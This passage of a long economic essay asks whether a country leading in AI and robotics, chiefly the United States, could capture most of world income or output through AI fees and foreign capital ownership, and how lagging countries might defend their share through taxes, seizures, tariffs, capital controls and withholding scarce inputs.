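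However, a factory in Germany can also raise American GDP. The $50 million fee pays for an imported input, so it counts toward American GDP even though the robots are in Germany. If an American company owned the factory, it could also move the factory's profit from German to American GDP by charging its German subsidiary a high price for AI.

### Would a provider sell its best AI?

In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo objects that a provider far ahead of its rivals would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second-best. Customers would still buy, because everything else on the market would be much worse. A German robot maker might get rich using what it bought, but it couldn't buy the tools it needed to catch up.

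Kokotajlo thinks the income matters mainly as a way to build a robot economy. A company could sell drugs, films and software and spend the proceeds on the raw materials and labour it needed. Once its robot economy was large enough, money would hardly matter. But the income could considerably speed up the early stages. The United States now has about $6.5 trillion a year left for investment after consumption, and fees equal to 8 percent of world income would add another $10 trillion.

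Davidson thinks this depends on a monopoly, since rival providers would compete to sell their best AI. Even a monopolist might sell to everyone if it made only AI and left other products to its customers. It would have no reason to favour American manufacturers over German ones, so the US government would have to intervene to keep the profits from those products at home.

### An upper limit on the fees

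The most a leader could earn by replacing foreign workers, as a share of world income, is

(1 − s) × w × r × p

where s is the leader's own share of world income, w is the share of income that goes to workers, r is the share of wages that pays for remote work, and p is the price of AI as a fraction of the wage it replaces.

For the United States, s is about 25 percent at market exchange rates. The International Labour Organization puts w at about 52 percent. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46 percent of American wages. Poorer countries have fewer such jobs, so 40 percent is a generous figure for r. If p is 1, the fees come to 15.6 percent of world income, or about $20 trillion a year.

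The price depends on how much competition the provider faces. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, a model of countries that import AI agents, uses the rule

P = ζW + (1 − ζ)C

where W is what a person would cost, C is what the AI costs the provider, and ζ is the provider's bargaining power. Under full competition ζ is 0 and the price equals the provider's cost. As ζ approaches 1, the price approaches the wage.

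According to *Where will call center workers go*, a call answered by a person costs $2 to $10, and one answered by an AI agent will probably cost pennies. The next table therefore sets C at 1 percent of W. Its last two columns give the American share of world income, one assuming that the workers AI replaces in the United States and abroad find new jobs at the same pay, and the other assuming that they don't.

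| Bargaining power (ζ) | Price relative to wage | Fees from abroad | US share, no new jobs | US share, new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (competition) | 1% | $0.2 trillion | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 51% | $10 trillion | 33% | 32% |
| 1 (monopoly) | 100% | $20 trillion | 41% | 38% |

Even a monopoly on remote work would not by itself give the United States a majority of world income. If AI and robots replaced every foreign worker, including manual ones, the United States could reach half of world income by charging 64 percent of those workers' wages. But part of that price would pay for the robots, which other countries might build.

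Wages would probably fall, which would lower the limit. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI and find that displaced workers crowd into other jobs and push down pay there. Firms can then hire people for less, so the AI provider can't charge as much for replacing them. If pay for remote work halved, a monopolist's fees would fall to about $10 trillion.

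However, wages do not limit the price of work that no person can do. An AI that could design a much better robot in a week would have no human competitor, and its owner could charge according to the design's value. This is closer to Kokotajlo's scenario, where the provider's AI is far more capable than any human. The 16 percent limit therefore applies to replacing today's remote workers, not to everything an AI company might sell.

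### What AI companies earned in 2026

Actual sales are far below these figures but growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

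At those rates, the two companies together earn about $118 billion a year, or 0.09 percent of world GDP. If a third of that comes from abroad, their foreign sales are about $39 billion. Those sales would have to grow about 500-fold to reach the monopolist's $20 trillion.

Anthropic's results also look more like those of a company facing competition than those of a monopoly. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8 percent of revenue, but returned to a loss in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This is weak evidence, because a company expecting a monopoly later might also spend heavily now.

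A country can gain more than its AI companies do, because those companies may buy from other domestic companies. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, and the main recipients are Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). All four are American, although much of the hardware comes from Asia.

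Anthropic also expects a shortage of computing power to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. If so, the owners of chips and data centres could charge high prices even if AI companies competed fiercely. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could earn much more than in the table's competitive case, even if no AI company had a monopoly.

### Falling prices and rival models

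The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Levy Yeyati cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell almost 300-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (small units of text). Total revenue still rose because customers used far more AI and moved to better models.

Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, so they could switch to a rival. They could also run an open-weight model themselves, and the best of these are only months behind the leading models. A provider can therefore charge a large premium only for abilities that its rivals don't have yet.

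Competition may not last. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds falling prices and some competition for the technology giants, but also significant risks from the structure of AI markets. Athey and Scott Morton think a few companies, or just one, could come to dominate through economies of scale, exclusive data and control of the software customers use to reach AI.

### Call centres and outsourcing

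If AI were already replacing remote workers on a large scale, call centres would be among the first places affected. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, but they may have moved some of that work abroad instead of giving it to AI.

Outsource Accelerator reports that the call-centre workforce in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Most of those years came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so this growth is only weak evidence that AI isn't replacing these workers.

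AI may even help these workers compete. Fortune describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks better translation makes it easier to trade labour between countries. Another explanation is that AI isn't good enough yet. *Where will call center workers go* reports that several companies dismissed their call-centre staff and then rehired them, and that customers strongly prefer to deal with people. That preference might outlast AI's current shortcomings, but AGI would probably remove most of both advantages for human workers.

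An American company that replaced a call centre in Manila with American AI would also raise the American share of world output, because it would import less. But outsourcing is too small to change that share much. India exported about $224 billion of technology and business services in the year to March 2025, and the Philippines about $38 billion in 2024, according to their industry associations. Together, these exports equal 0.2 percent of world GDP, although the Philippines' exports equal about 8 percent of its GDP.

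### When buying AI makes a country poorer

A leader's share of world income could also rise because its customers' incomes fall. In Levy Yeyati's model, this can happen once wages reach the lowest level that people will accept, because workers who lose their jobs to AI then can't find other paid work. A country that buys foreign AI has to pay for it with exports. If the AI replaces workers in local services, such as accounting for domestic firms, exports don't rise, so residents have to spend less on other things and local businesses shrink.

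Using Brazil's 2014 economy as a reference, Levy Yeyati finds that more AI in local services lowers value added at constant prices whenever ζ is above about 0.15, however cheap the AI is to run. Suppose an AI agent costs 5 cents to run and replaces $5 of human work. With ζ at 0.15, it sells for 79 cents. The firm that buys it saves 84 percent, but the country produces less.

For exporters, the threshold is about 0.66, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the AI. Consumers can gain even when national income falls, because services get cheaper. Levy Yeyati has no data on providers' actual bargaining power. The losses also depend on displaced workers staying idle, and if those workers find other jobs, AI that saves money raises output.

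Dependence could also raise the price over time. As fewer people do a job, a country loses the skills it would need to go back to human workers, so the provider can charge more when the contract is renewed. A rival provider would limit the increase, because the customer would not pay more than the rival's price plus the cost of switching.

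## Could a leader come to own the automated capital of other countries?

A leader could receive most of the world's income without producing most of its output if its residents owned enough of the machines in other countries. The United States is far from that position. Foreigners own much more in the country than Americans own abroad, so part of the profit from an American lead would go to other countries.

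### Why ownership matters more when machines do the work

Capital owners now receive 47 percent of world income and workers receive the rest, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*. If machines did nearly all the work, almost all of a country's income could go to foreign capital owners.

A leader's share of world income is

s + (1 − s) × a × f − s × a × h

where s is its share of world output, a is the share of income that goes to capital, f is the share of other countries' capital that the leader owns, and h is the share of the leader's capital that foreigners own.

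Suppose a leader produces 40 percent of world output and owns 30 percent of the capital elsewhere. If capital earns 90 percent of income, the leader receives its own 40 percent plus 16 percent from abroad, or 56 percent of world income. If foreigners own 20 percent of the leader's capital, they receive 7 percent of world income and the leader keeps 49 percent. The table repeats the calculation for cases where capital earns a smaller share of income.

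| Capital's share of income | Leader's income, no foreign owners | Leader's income, foreigners own 20% of its capital |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (today) | 48% | 45% |
| 70% | 53% | 47% |
| 90% | 56% | 49% |

Owning 30 percent of everyone else's capital would be extraordinary. If capital were spread in proportion to output, the leader's foreign holdings would equal 18 percent of the world's capital. All countries' foreign holdings together come to about a fifth of global wealth, according to Nievas and Sodano (2024), in *Has the US Exorbitant Privilege Become a Rich World Privilege?*

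### Why ownership might concentrate

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow until a war or another shock reverses it. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

As long as production needs workers, capital accumulation limits itself, because each extra machine earns less and wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare this to the owners of a desert's oases digging new ones until the desert becomes a swamp and they earn less from their water, despite having far more of it to sell.

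If robots needed no workers, they would stay useful as their number grew, so nearly all income would eventually go to their owners. Those who saved more or earned higher returns would then own an ever larger share of the robots, and rising wages would no longer help everyone else catch up.

Recent evidence on this limit is mixed. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) finds that global wealth rose from about 390 to 625 percent of annual net output between 1980 and 2025. The average return on capital fell from 7.5 to 5.6 percent, as one would expect if extra machines were becoming less useful. But capital's share of income, net of depreciation, rose from 29 to 36 percent. Machines may already be replacing workers more easily than Trammell and Patel assume, or, as Bauluz and colleagues suggest, owners may have gained bargaining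 power.

Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn higher returns, because many fast-growing companies stay private. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Much of the value of such companies lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, and publishing the details could destroy that value. They point out that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American can't do so through an ordinary retirement account.

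This advantage may not last. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Trammell and Patel accept that AI could make private companies easier to value or help small savers invest together. Large investors in any country have the advantage, so it wouldn't necessarily help the leader's residents.

Imported machines and know-how have helped poorer countries catch up by making their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if robots replaced those workers, countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to their starting capital. Natural resources would help only some countries, since these resources earn about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

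### Would nearly all income go to capital?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but thinks a share near 100 percent requires extreme assumptions. Either no task worth paying a person to do can remain, or capital must keep growing relative to labour forever.

Capital can grow forever only if an additional machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Fast progress makes this harder because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, an additional machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns eventually fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to its owners.

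Returns could easily be high enough at first. Binder's basic estimate that output could double every year implies a return of about 100 percent after wear and tear. Albrecht's objection is stronger for the long run, when land or energy might become scarce. But even if capital earns only 70 percent of income, the leader in the example receives 53 percent of world income, provided foreigners own none of its capital.

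Commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, one reader raised a different objection, that AI systems may come to own most capital themselves. Rapid change would create new kinds of assets, which AI would understand better than human investors could. The nationality of today's shareholders would then matter much less.

### How differences in saving compound

If all income came from capital, a country's wealth would grow at its saving rate multiplied by its return on capital. Bauluz and colleagues put gross national saving at around 35 to 40 percent of GDP in East Asia and below 15 to 20 percent in North America. The table compares a country that saves 40 percent of its income with one that saves 20 percent.

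| Return on capital | Yearly growth in wealth, 40% saver | Yearly growth in wealth, 20% saver | Time for the high saver's relative wealth to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (today's average) | 2.2% | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 20% | 8% | 4% | 18 years |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 8 years |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 4.5 years |

If capital earned 100 percent a year, a rival that saved 40 percent of its income would take nine years to catch up with a leader that saved 20 percent and began with four times as much wealth. China saves a larger share of its income than the United States, so present saving habits would work against an American lead and reinforce a Chinese one.

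These habits might change if returns were this high. The regional rates are also only a rough guide, because on average more than half of gross saving just replaces worn-out capital.

Low saving would also slow the leader's own growth. If its capital returned 100 percent a year and it saved 20 percent of that income, its wealth would take almost four years to double. To double its capital every year, it would have to reinvest all its income or attract foreign investors, who would then own part of what it built.

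### Would capital flow towards the leader?

While only the leader had robots that could replace most workers, investment there would probably earn the highest returns. Foreign capital would then flow in, as it does in Benzell and colleagues' model.

Foreigners' net purchases of American shares rose from $307.5 billion in 2024 to $720.1 billion in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Figures from a Federal Reserve database, FRED's *Foreign Net Transactions of U.S. Equity Securities* (2026), add up to another $269 billion in the first five months of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2025) attributes part of the demand to the dominance of AI companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. This is only weak evidence about where automated factories would go, because most share purchases transfer ownership of existing companies rather than pay for new factories.

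Once robots could work anywhere, capital might flow out of the leading country instead. Trammell and Patel argue that the shortage of skilled workers now keeps factories out of many places. Without that limit, owners could build wherever taxes were low, at least until natural resources became scarce.

High returns would also let owners shift their capital between countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and starts putting all new investment into one of them. The investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at 100 percent.

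Foreign investment in the leader would raise its GDP but give foreigners a claim on its profits. Investment by the leader abroad would raise other countries' GDP and the leader's foreign income. To increase its net ownership abroad through saving, the leader would have to save more than it invested at home. The United States saves less than it invests at home, and its current-account deficit was 2.9 percent of GDP in early 2026.

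An American AI company could also use its highly valued shares to buy foreign manufacturers. But the manufacturers' former owners would then own part of the AI company, so they would share in its later profits.

### Britain's foreign wealth before 1914

Britain shows how much one country could own abroad. *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025) estimates that in 1914 Britain's foreign assets exceeded its foreign debts by 180 to 185 percent of its GDP, or 17 percent of world GDP. *An exorbitant privilege in the first age of international financial integration* (van Hombeeck, 2017) gives a lower range of 120 to 160 percent of Britain's GDP.

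Nievas and Piketty estimate that Britain received net foreign income worth 10 to 11 percent of its GDP each year. This income made British investors rich, but Britain's economy was less than a tenth of the world's, so its share of world income rose by only about one percentage point and remained far below a majority.

Britain built up this wealth through transfers from its colonies as well as trade. Between 1800 and 1914 it imported more goods than it exported, and paid for the difference with shipping and other services, foreign investment income and colonial transfers. The transfers mattered most at the start. Between 1800 and 1840 they totaled 58 percent of Britain's 1840 GDP, more than its foreign investment income in those years. Once Britain owned enough foreign assets, their income paid for further investment.

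*Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism* (Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu, 2017) finds that establishing direct political control over a territory made foreign investments there less risky. A leader in automation that avoided coercion would lack this protection, and other governments could tax or seize its factories abroad.

Europe's foreign wealth, which had taken a century to build, vanished between 1914 and 1950. The World Inequality Lab attributes the loss to the two world wars, revolutions and decolonisation.

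### What the United States owns and owes

American residents owned $46.97 trillion of foreign assets in mid-2026, and foreigners had $69.39 trillion of claims on the United States, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *International Investment Position* (2026). The difference of $22.42 trillion is about 69 percent of American GDP, or 17.5 percent of world GDP. Relative to the world economy, the United States is therefore about as large a net debtor as Britain was a net creditor in 1914.

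The size of this debt depends heavily on how statisticians value companies and other assets. In *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (June 2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis cut its estimate for the end of 2025 from $27.54 trillion to $21.87 trillion, after changes that included a better method for valuing foreign-owned businesses.

So far, the debt has cost the United States little. In the last quarter of 2025, the country received $3.4 billion more income from abroad than it paid out, although it paid out more than it received in the next quarter. Because foreigners have invested much more in the United States than Americans have invested abroad, Americans had to earn about one and a half times as much per dollar invested as foreigners did to break even.

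An AI boom could change that, because foreigners have moved from bonds, which pay a fixed amount, to shares, whose owners gain when profits rise. Shares made up 23 percent of foreigners' American securities in 2009 and 56 percent in 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). In June 2025 foreigners held $19.9 trillion of American shares, or 18.3 percent of the total, up from 11 percent in 2008.

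### How foreign shareholders could share the gains

If foreigners own AI companies in the same proportion as other American companies, they will receive about 18 cents of every dollar paid to shareholders. A leader that produced 60 percent of world output would keep only 49 percent of world income if capital earned 90 percent of the leader's income, foreigners owned 20 percent of the leader's capital, and the leader owned nothing abroad.

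A follower could therefore gain from automation before it had any robots of its own. Norway, which has invested much of its oil revenue abroad through a government-owned investment fund, has net foreign wealth of around 300 percent of its GDP. If that wealth earned 20 percent a year, the income would equal 60 percent of Norway's GDP.

Foreign governments and their central banks and funds held $2.46 trillion of American shares in April 2026, according to FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Equity Securities* (2026). That is about an eighth of all foreign-held American shares, so private investors would receive most of the gains on foreign-held shares. Large funds could also invest in AI companies before those companies went public, as in Trammell and Patel's example of Oman.

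The gains would go mainly to countries that are already rich. Advanced economies hold $26.4 trillion of American securities, while emerging economies hold $4.7 trillion, much of it in safer assets owned by governments. The World Inequality Lab finds that South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa all owe more abroad than they own. Governments there could buy AI shares now only by borrowing or cutting other spending.

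## How could lagging countries defend their share?

A leader that owns factories abroad can keep the profits only if other governments let it. Those governments could tax the factories, take them over, limit what foreigners may buy, protect local manufacturers or refuse to sell the leader something it needs. Many of these measures change only who receives the income from production. To defend its share of world output, a lagging country has to change where production happens or how fast production grows.

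### Why a finished factory strengthens the host

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host country. Before investing, a company can choose another country, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a mine or plant that it can't move, the government can demand better terms for itself. This shift is called the "obsolescing bargain", and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes it as the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

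Suppose an American company is considering a $10 billion robot factory in Poland. The factory would earn $3 billion a year, and the company wants a return of at least 15 percent, or $1.5 billion, so Poland can take at most $1.5 billion a year in tax. Once the factory is built, the company could recover only $2 billion by dismantling it and selling the machines. It will then keep the factory running as long as it earns at least 15 percent of that $2 billion after tax, or $0.3 billion a year, so Poland can demand up to $2.7 billion.

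Saudi Arabia used this shift to take over its oil industry. American companies had found the oil and built the wells through a joint company, Aramco. The Saudi government acquired 25 percent of Aramco in 1973, 60 percent in 1974 and the rest by 1980. It compensated the owners and kept many of the American staff, and the nationalisation was not reversed.

Iran nationalised the oilfields and refinery of the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951 but could not keep control of them. Britain organised a boycott, the company's technicians left, and Iran's oil exports fell almost to nothing. In 1953 a coup backed by the American and British intelligence services removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A year later, a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry and received half of its profits.

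A leader that avoided coercion could not stage a coup, but the boycott had greatly damaged Iran before the coup, because Iran needed foreign buyers and they could get their oil elsewhere. A country that seized a factory making goods for its own people would be less exposed to an export boycott, but it might still need the owner's spare parts and software.

### Could the owner switch the factory off?

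The obsolescing bargain depends on the host country being able to use what it seizes. In 2022 Russian soldiers took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, where the machines were useless because someone had locked them remotely. A factory run by an AI model in an American data centre would be just as easy to stop from a distance.

An owner's threat to shut down a factory is weaker in a tax dispute than after a seizure. An owner who shuts it down to resist a tax loses its own profit too, but once the government has taken the factory, the owner has little left to lose.

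A host country could prepare for a seizure by requiring the factory to run on local servers, or it could replace the owner's AI with an open-weight model. If a replacement could earn 60 percent of the Polish factory's original profit, Poland would get $1.8 billion a year by seizing the factory. Without a replacement, Poland would get nothing, and the company could resist much larger tax demands. The host therefore has more bargaining power today, when open-weight models are only a short way behind closed ones, than it would if they were several years behind or if it were short of chips to run them.

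Host countries would also be more tempted to seize foreign-owned assets than in Vernon's time, because a robot factory might be able to produce more robot factories, which an oil well can't do for itself. Companies would have good reason to keep some essential part of the process at home, such as making the robots' chips.

### Limits on foreign purchases

A government can also stop foreigners from buying domestic companies. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based developer of AI agents with a Chinese parent company, for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating shortly afterwards and ordered Meta to undo the deal on national security grounds, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the order as part of an effort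 to keep American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

China reversed Meta's completed purchase of Manus, even though Manus had already moved its headquarters abroad. By June 2026, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). A month later, the Chinese company Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (Li, 2026, *Tencent seeks control of Manus*). Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again.

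Such limits may lead founders to start their companies elsewhere, where they can sell to the highest bidder. They also protect less than they seem to. A sale at a fair price doesn't make a country poorer, since the sellers could invest the money in the leader's AI companies. And if the world's capital doubled every year, today's factories would make up 3 percent of the total after five years, so a leader could gain most of the world's capital by building new factories, without buying existing ones.

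### Capital controls

Capital controls restrict how much money people can move across borders. A lagging country could use them to keep its savings at home even when investments in the leading country earned more. Suppose Indian savers could earn 50 percent a year in the United States but 10 percent at home. Keeping $100 billion in India would add $10 billion a year in profits to Indian output, plus the wages of anyone who worked with the machines that money bought. But the savers would give up $50 billion a year from abroad. If the added wages came to less than $40 billion a year, India's total income would fall even though its output rose.

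Capital controls also get harder to enforce as the difference between returns at home and abroad grows. For example, a company can move money out of the country by overpaying a foreign supplier that it secretly owns, and returns of 50 percent abroad would give it a strong incentive to do so.

### Taxes on profits and digital services

Lagging countries could let foreigners own capital and tax the income from it. In the earlier example, a leader that produced 40 percent of world output and owned 30 percent of the capital elsewhere received 56 percent of world income. If other countries taxed its profits from that capital at more than about 38 percent, its share of world income would fall below half, though its share of world output would still be 40 percent.

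The leader's companies could avoid much of this tax by overcharging their foreign factories for AI. Digital services taxes are harder to avoid this way because they apply to a company's revenue from local customers, wherever it reports its profits. They would work best against a monopoly. If a provider charges a German factory $50 million for AI that costs $3 million to run, a 10 percent tax would raise $5 million and leave the provider a $42 million profit, so it would still want to sell. If competition pushed the price down to $3 million, the tax would raise at most $0.3 million, and the factory would probably pay it through a higher price.

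The United States has tried to deter digital services taxes. On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed one on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. More than a dozen countries already had such taxes (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The EU held its position, although it had just ratified a trade deal with the United States (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). In November, EU leaders were open to confronting Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico.

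The threat is strong because European countries sell far more to the United States than a digital tax would raise. Automation could weaken the threat, because other countries would have fewer exports to lose if American robots made most of what Americans buy. But the US government could threaten to cut off their access to AI instead.

Countries have also agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with revenues above €750 million. A country that taxes such a company's profits at a lower rate can add a top-up tax. Under the original design, other countries could collect the difference if it didn't. In January 2026, after American objections, the participating countries exempted American-owned groups from this collection by other countries, but each country can still tax the profits these groups report in its own territory.

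Revenue from the OECD's top-up tax goes where companies report their profits, which may be far from their factories and customers. A country where American companies operate many robots would gain little from the tax if those companies reported their profits in Ireland. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

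### Can a tariff capture the leader's gains?

A country that buys a large share of the world's imports of some product can use a tariff to push down the price that foreign sellers receive. The tariff that gains the most for the importing country is

t = 1/ε

where ε is the percentage by which foreign sellers reduce supply when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. If ε is 4, the best tariff is 25 percent. For a small country, ε is practically infinite because sellers can easily find other customers, so the best tariff is zero.

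Suppose a lagging country imports 1,000 robots a year at $100,000 each and then imposes a 20 percent tariff. Sellers cut their price to $95,000, buyers pay $114,000 including the tariff, and imports fall to 800. The country saves $5,000 on each robot it still imports, or $4 million in total. It loses about $1.4 million because buyers who valued a robot at between $100,000 and $114,000 no longer get one. Its net gain is about $2.6 million.

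In practice, sellers may not cut their prices that much. The average American tariff rose from about 3 percent at the start of 2025 to a peak of about 16 percent in September. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) finds that about 90 percent of the increase appeared in import prices, so foreign sellers absorbed only about a tenth. At that rate, the follower in the example would lose about $1 million. An importer smaller than the United States would probably influence prices even less. A robot maker with a monopoly might absorb more of the tariff, since it would have a large profit margin to cut.

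The example also leaves out the most important drawback, slower growth. If robots build more robots and their number doubles every year, a country that starts with 800 robots instead of 1,000 stays about four months behind where it would have been. The government could make up most of the difference, but only if it spent the $15.2 million of tariff revenue on more robots, enough for about 160.

American policy in 2025 and 2026 reflects the same tradeoff, as even a government strongly committed to tariffs tried not to tax the machines it most needed. After the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, the administration replaced them under other laws. Electronics and computer chips largely escaped the tariffs, according to Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026), which reports estimates by the credit-rating company Fitch.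 Imports of these goods rose from $340 billion in 2024 to an annual rate of about $800 billion in early 2026, while imports from China fell by 43 percent. In November the administration proposed tariffs of 20 percent on China and 15 percent on the EU, again with exemptions for chips and other high-tech goods needed for the AI build-out, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026).

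Tariffs can also protect a lagging country's robot makers while they learn, but the American experience with tariffs so far is discouraging. Although manufacturing shows signs of recovery, many economists think that more expensive materials and constantly changing tariff rates have held back investment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026).

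### Requiring investors to share technology

From the 1990s until 2022, China generally required foreign carmakers to share ownership of their Chinese passenger-car factories with local companies, though it exempted electric cars in 2018. The local partners received half or more of the profits and could learn how to make better cars. The rules' contribution to China's later success is unclear, because BYD, its largest electric-car maker, grew mostly outside these partnerships.

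Rules that require foreign investors to share their technology raise a lagging country's output more than a tax does, because a country that learns to build the machines no longer needs the investor. But companies accepted such rules in China to reach its enormous market. Bolivia could not demand the same terms unless it bargained as part of a larger bloc.

AI could also make shared ownership less useful, because local engineers in a joint factory might learn very little if the foreign partner's AI designed everything. Forethought asks whether American companies could instruct their AI not to help foreign companies copy new technologies. A host country could insist on receiving the designs and control software, but it would need good AI of its own to check that they were complete.

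### Withholding scarce inputs

A lagging country could also refuse to sell the leader something the leader can't easily replace. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. The following month, Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

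In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five more rare earths and covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China suspended these controls for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. In the same deal, the United States lowered some tariffs and paused a rule that would have extended its export controls to more Chinese companies.

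On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), but the April 2025 licences are still in force. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, though the ban still applies to military buyers (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

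These controls won concessions from the world's largest economy at little direct cost to China, because rare earths are a tiny part of its exports. The longer-term drawback is that they encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. An AI leader might also find substitutes quickly.

If growth were very fast, a shortage that stopped the leader's robot production for two years could cancel out a two-year head start. RAND's simulations suggest that denying supplies to a leader often works unless its technology already speeds up its own progress. But the shortage must not slow the followers too, and few of them control anything as hard to replace as China's rare earths or the Netherlands' chipmaking machines.

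### Which measures protect output?

The table uses the earlier example of a leader that produces 40 percent of world output and owns 30 percent of the capital elsewhere, with capital earning 90 percent of income. A "doubling" means that the followers' output doubles relative to the leader's.

| What the followers do | Leader's share of world output | Leader's share of world income |
|---|---|---|
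| Nothing | 40% | 56% |
| Tax the leader's profits at 15% | 40% | 54% |
| Tax the leader's profits at 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Seize the leader's factories, with no effect on growth | 40% | 40% |
| Seize the factories but lose one doubling | 57% | 57% |
| Gain one doubling through shared technology | 25% | 45% |

Seizing the factories is the most effective measure if the followers keep growing as before. But the owners may switch off the machines and stop investing. If the followers miss even one doubling of output as a result, the leader gains a majority of world output and ends up with a slightly larger share of world income than if the followers had done nothing.

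Lagging countries can protect their share of output directly by requiring technology sharing or withholding inputs. Capital controls can also protect it, but they reduce income. Tariffs protect output only if local industry learns faster than it loses access to cheap machines. Taxes, nationalisation and limits on foreign purchases mainly protect income.

A government could raise output by investing that income. In the example, a 50 percent tax would bring the followers about 13 percent of their GDP each year. If new capital returned 100 percent a year, as Binder's basic estimate implies, investing all the revenue in automated factories would add about 13 percentage points to their yearly growth. But if the leader's companies would have reinvested the same profits locally, the tax would change who owned the new factories without increasing how many were built.

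## Would the lead last once technology stops improving?

Eventually, researchers would find nearly all useful technology, and further progress would add little. Writers on long-run growth call this point technological maturity. If every country reached it, none could produce more than another from the same land, energy and materials, so shares of world output would tend towards shares of those resources. The leader could keep its majority only if it had acquired more resources while it was ahead.

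### How a 73 percent share could fall back to 25

Suppose a leader has 25 percent of the world's output and 25 percent of its resources. Its output doubles every year, and everyone else starts growing at the same rate three years later. Suppose also that resources limit each economy to ten doublings.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
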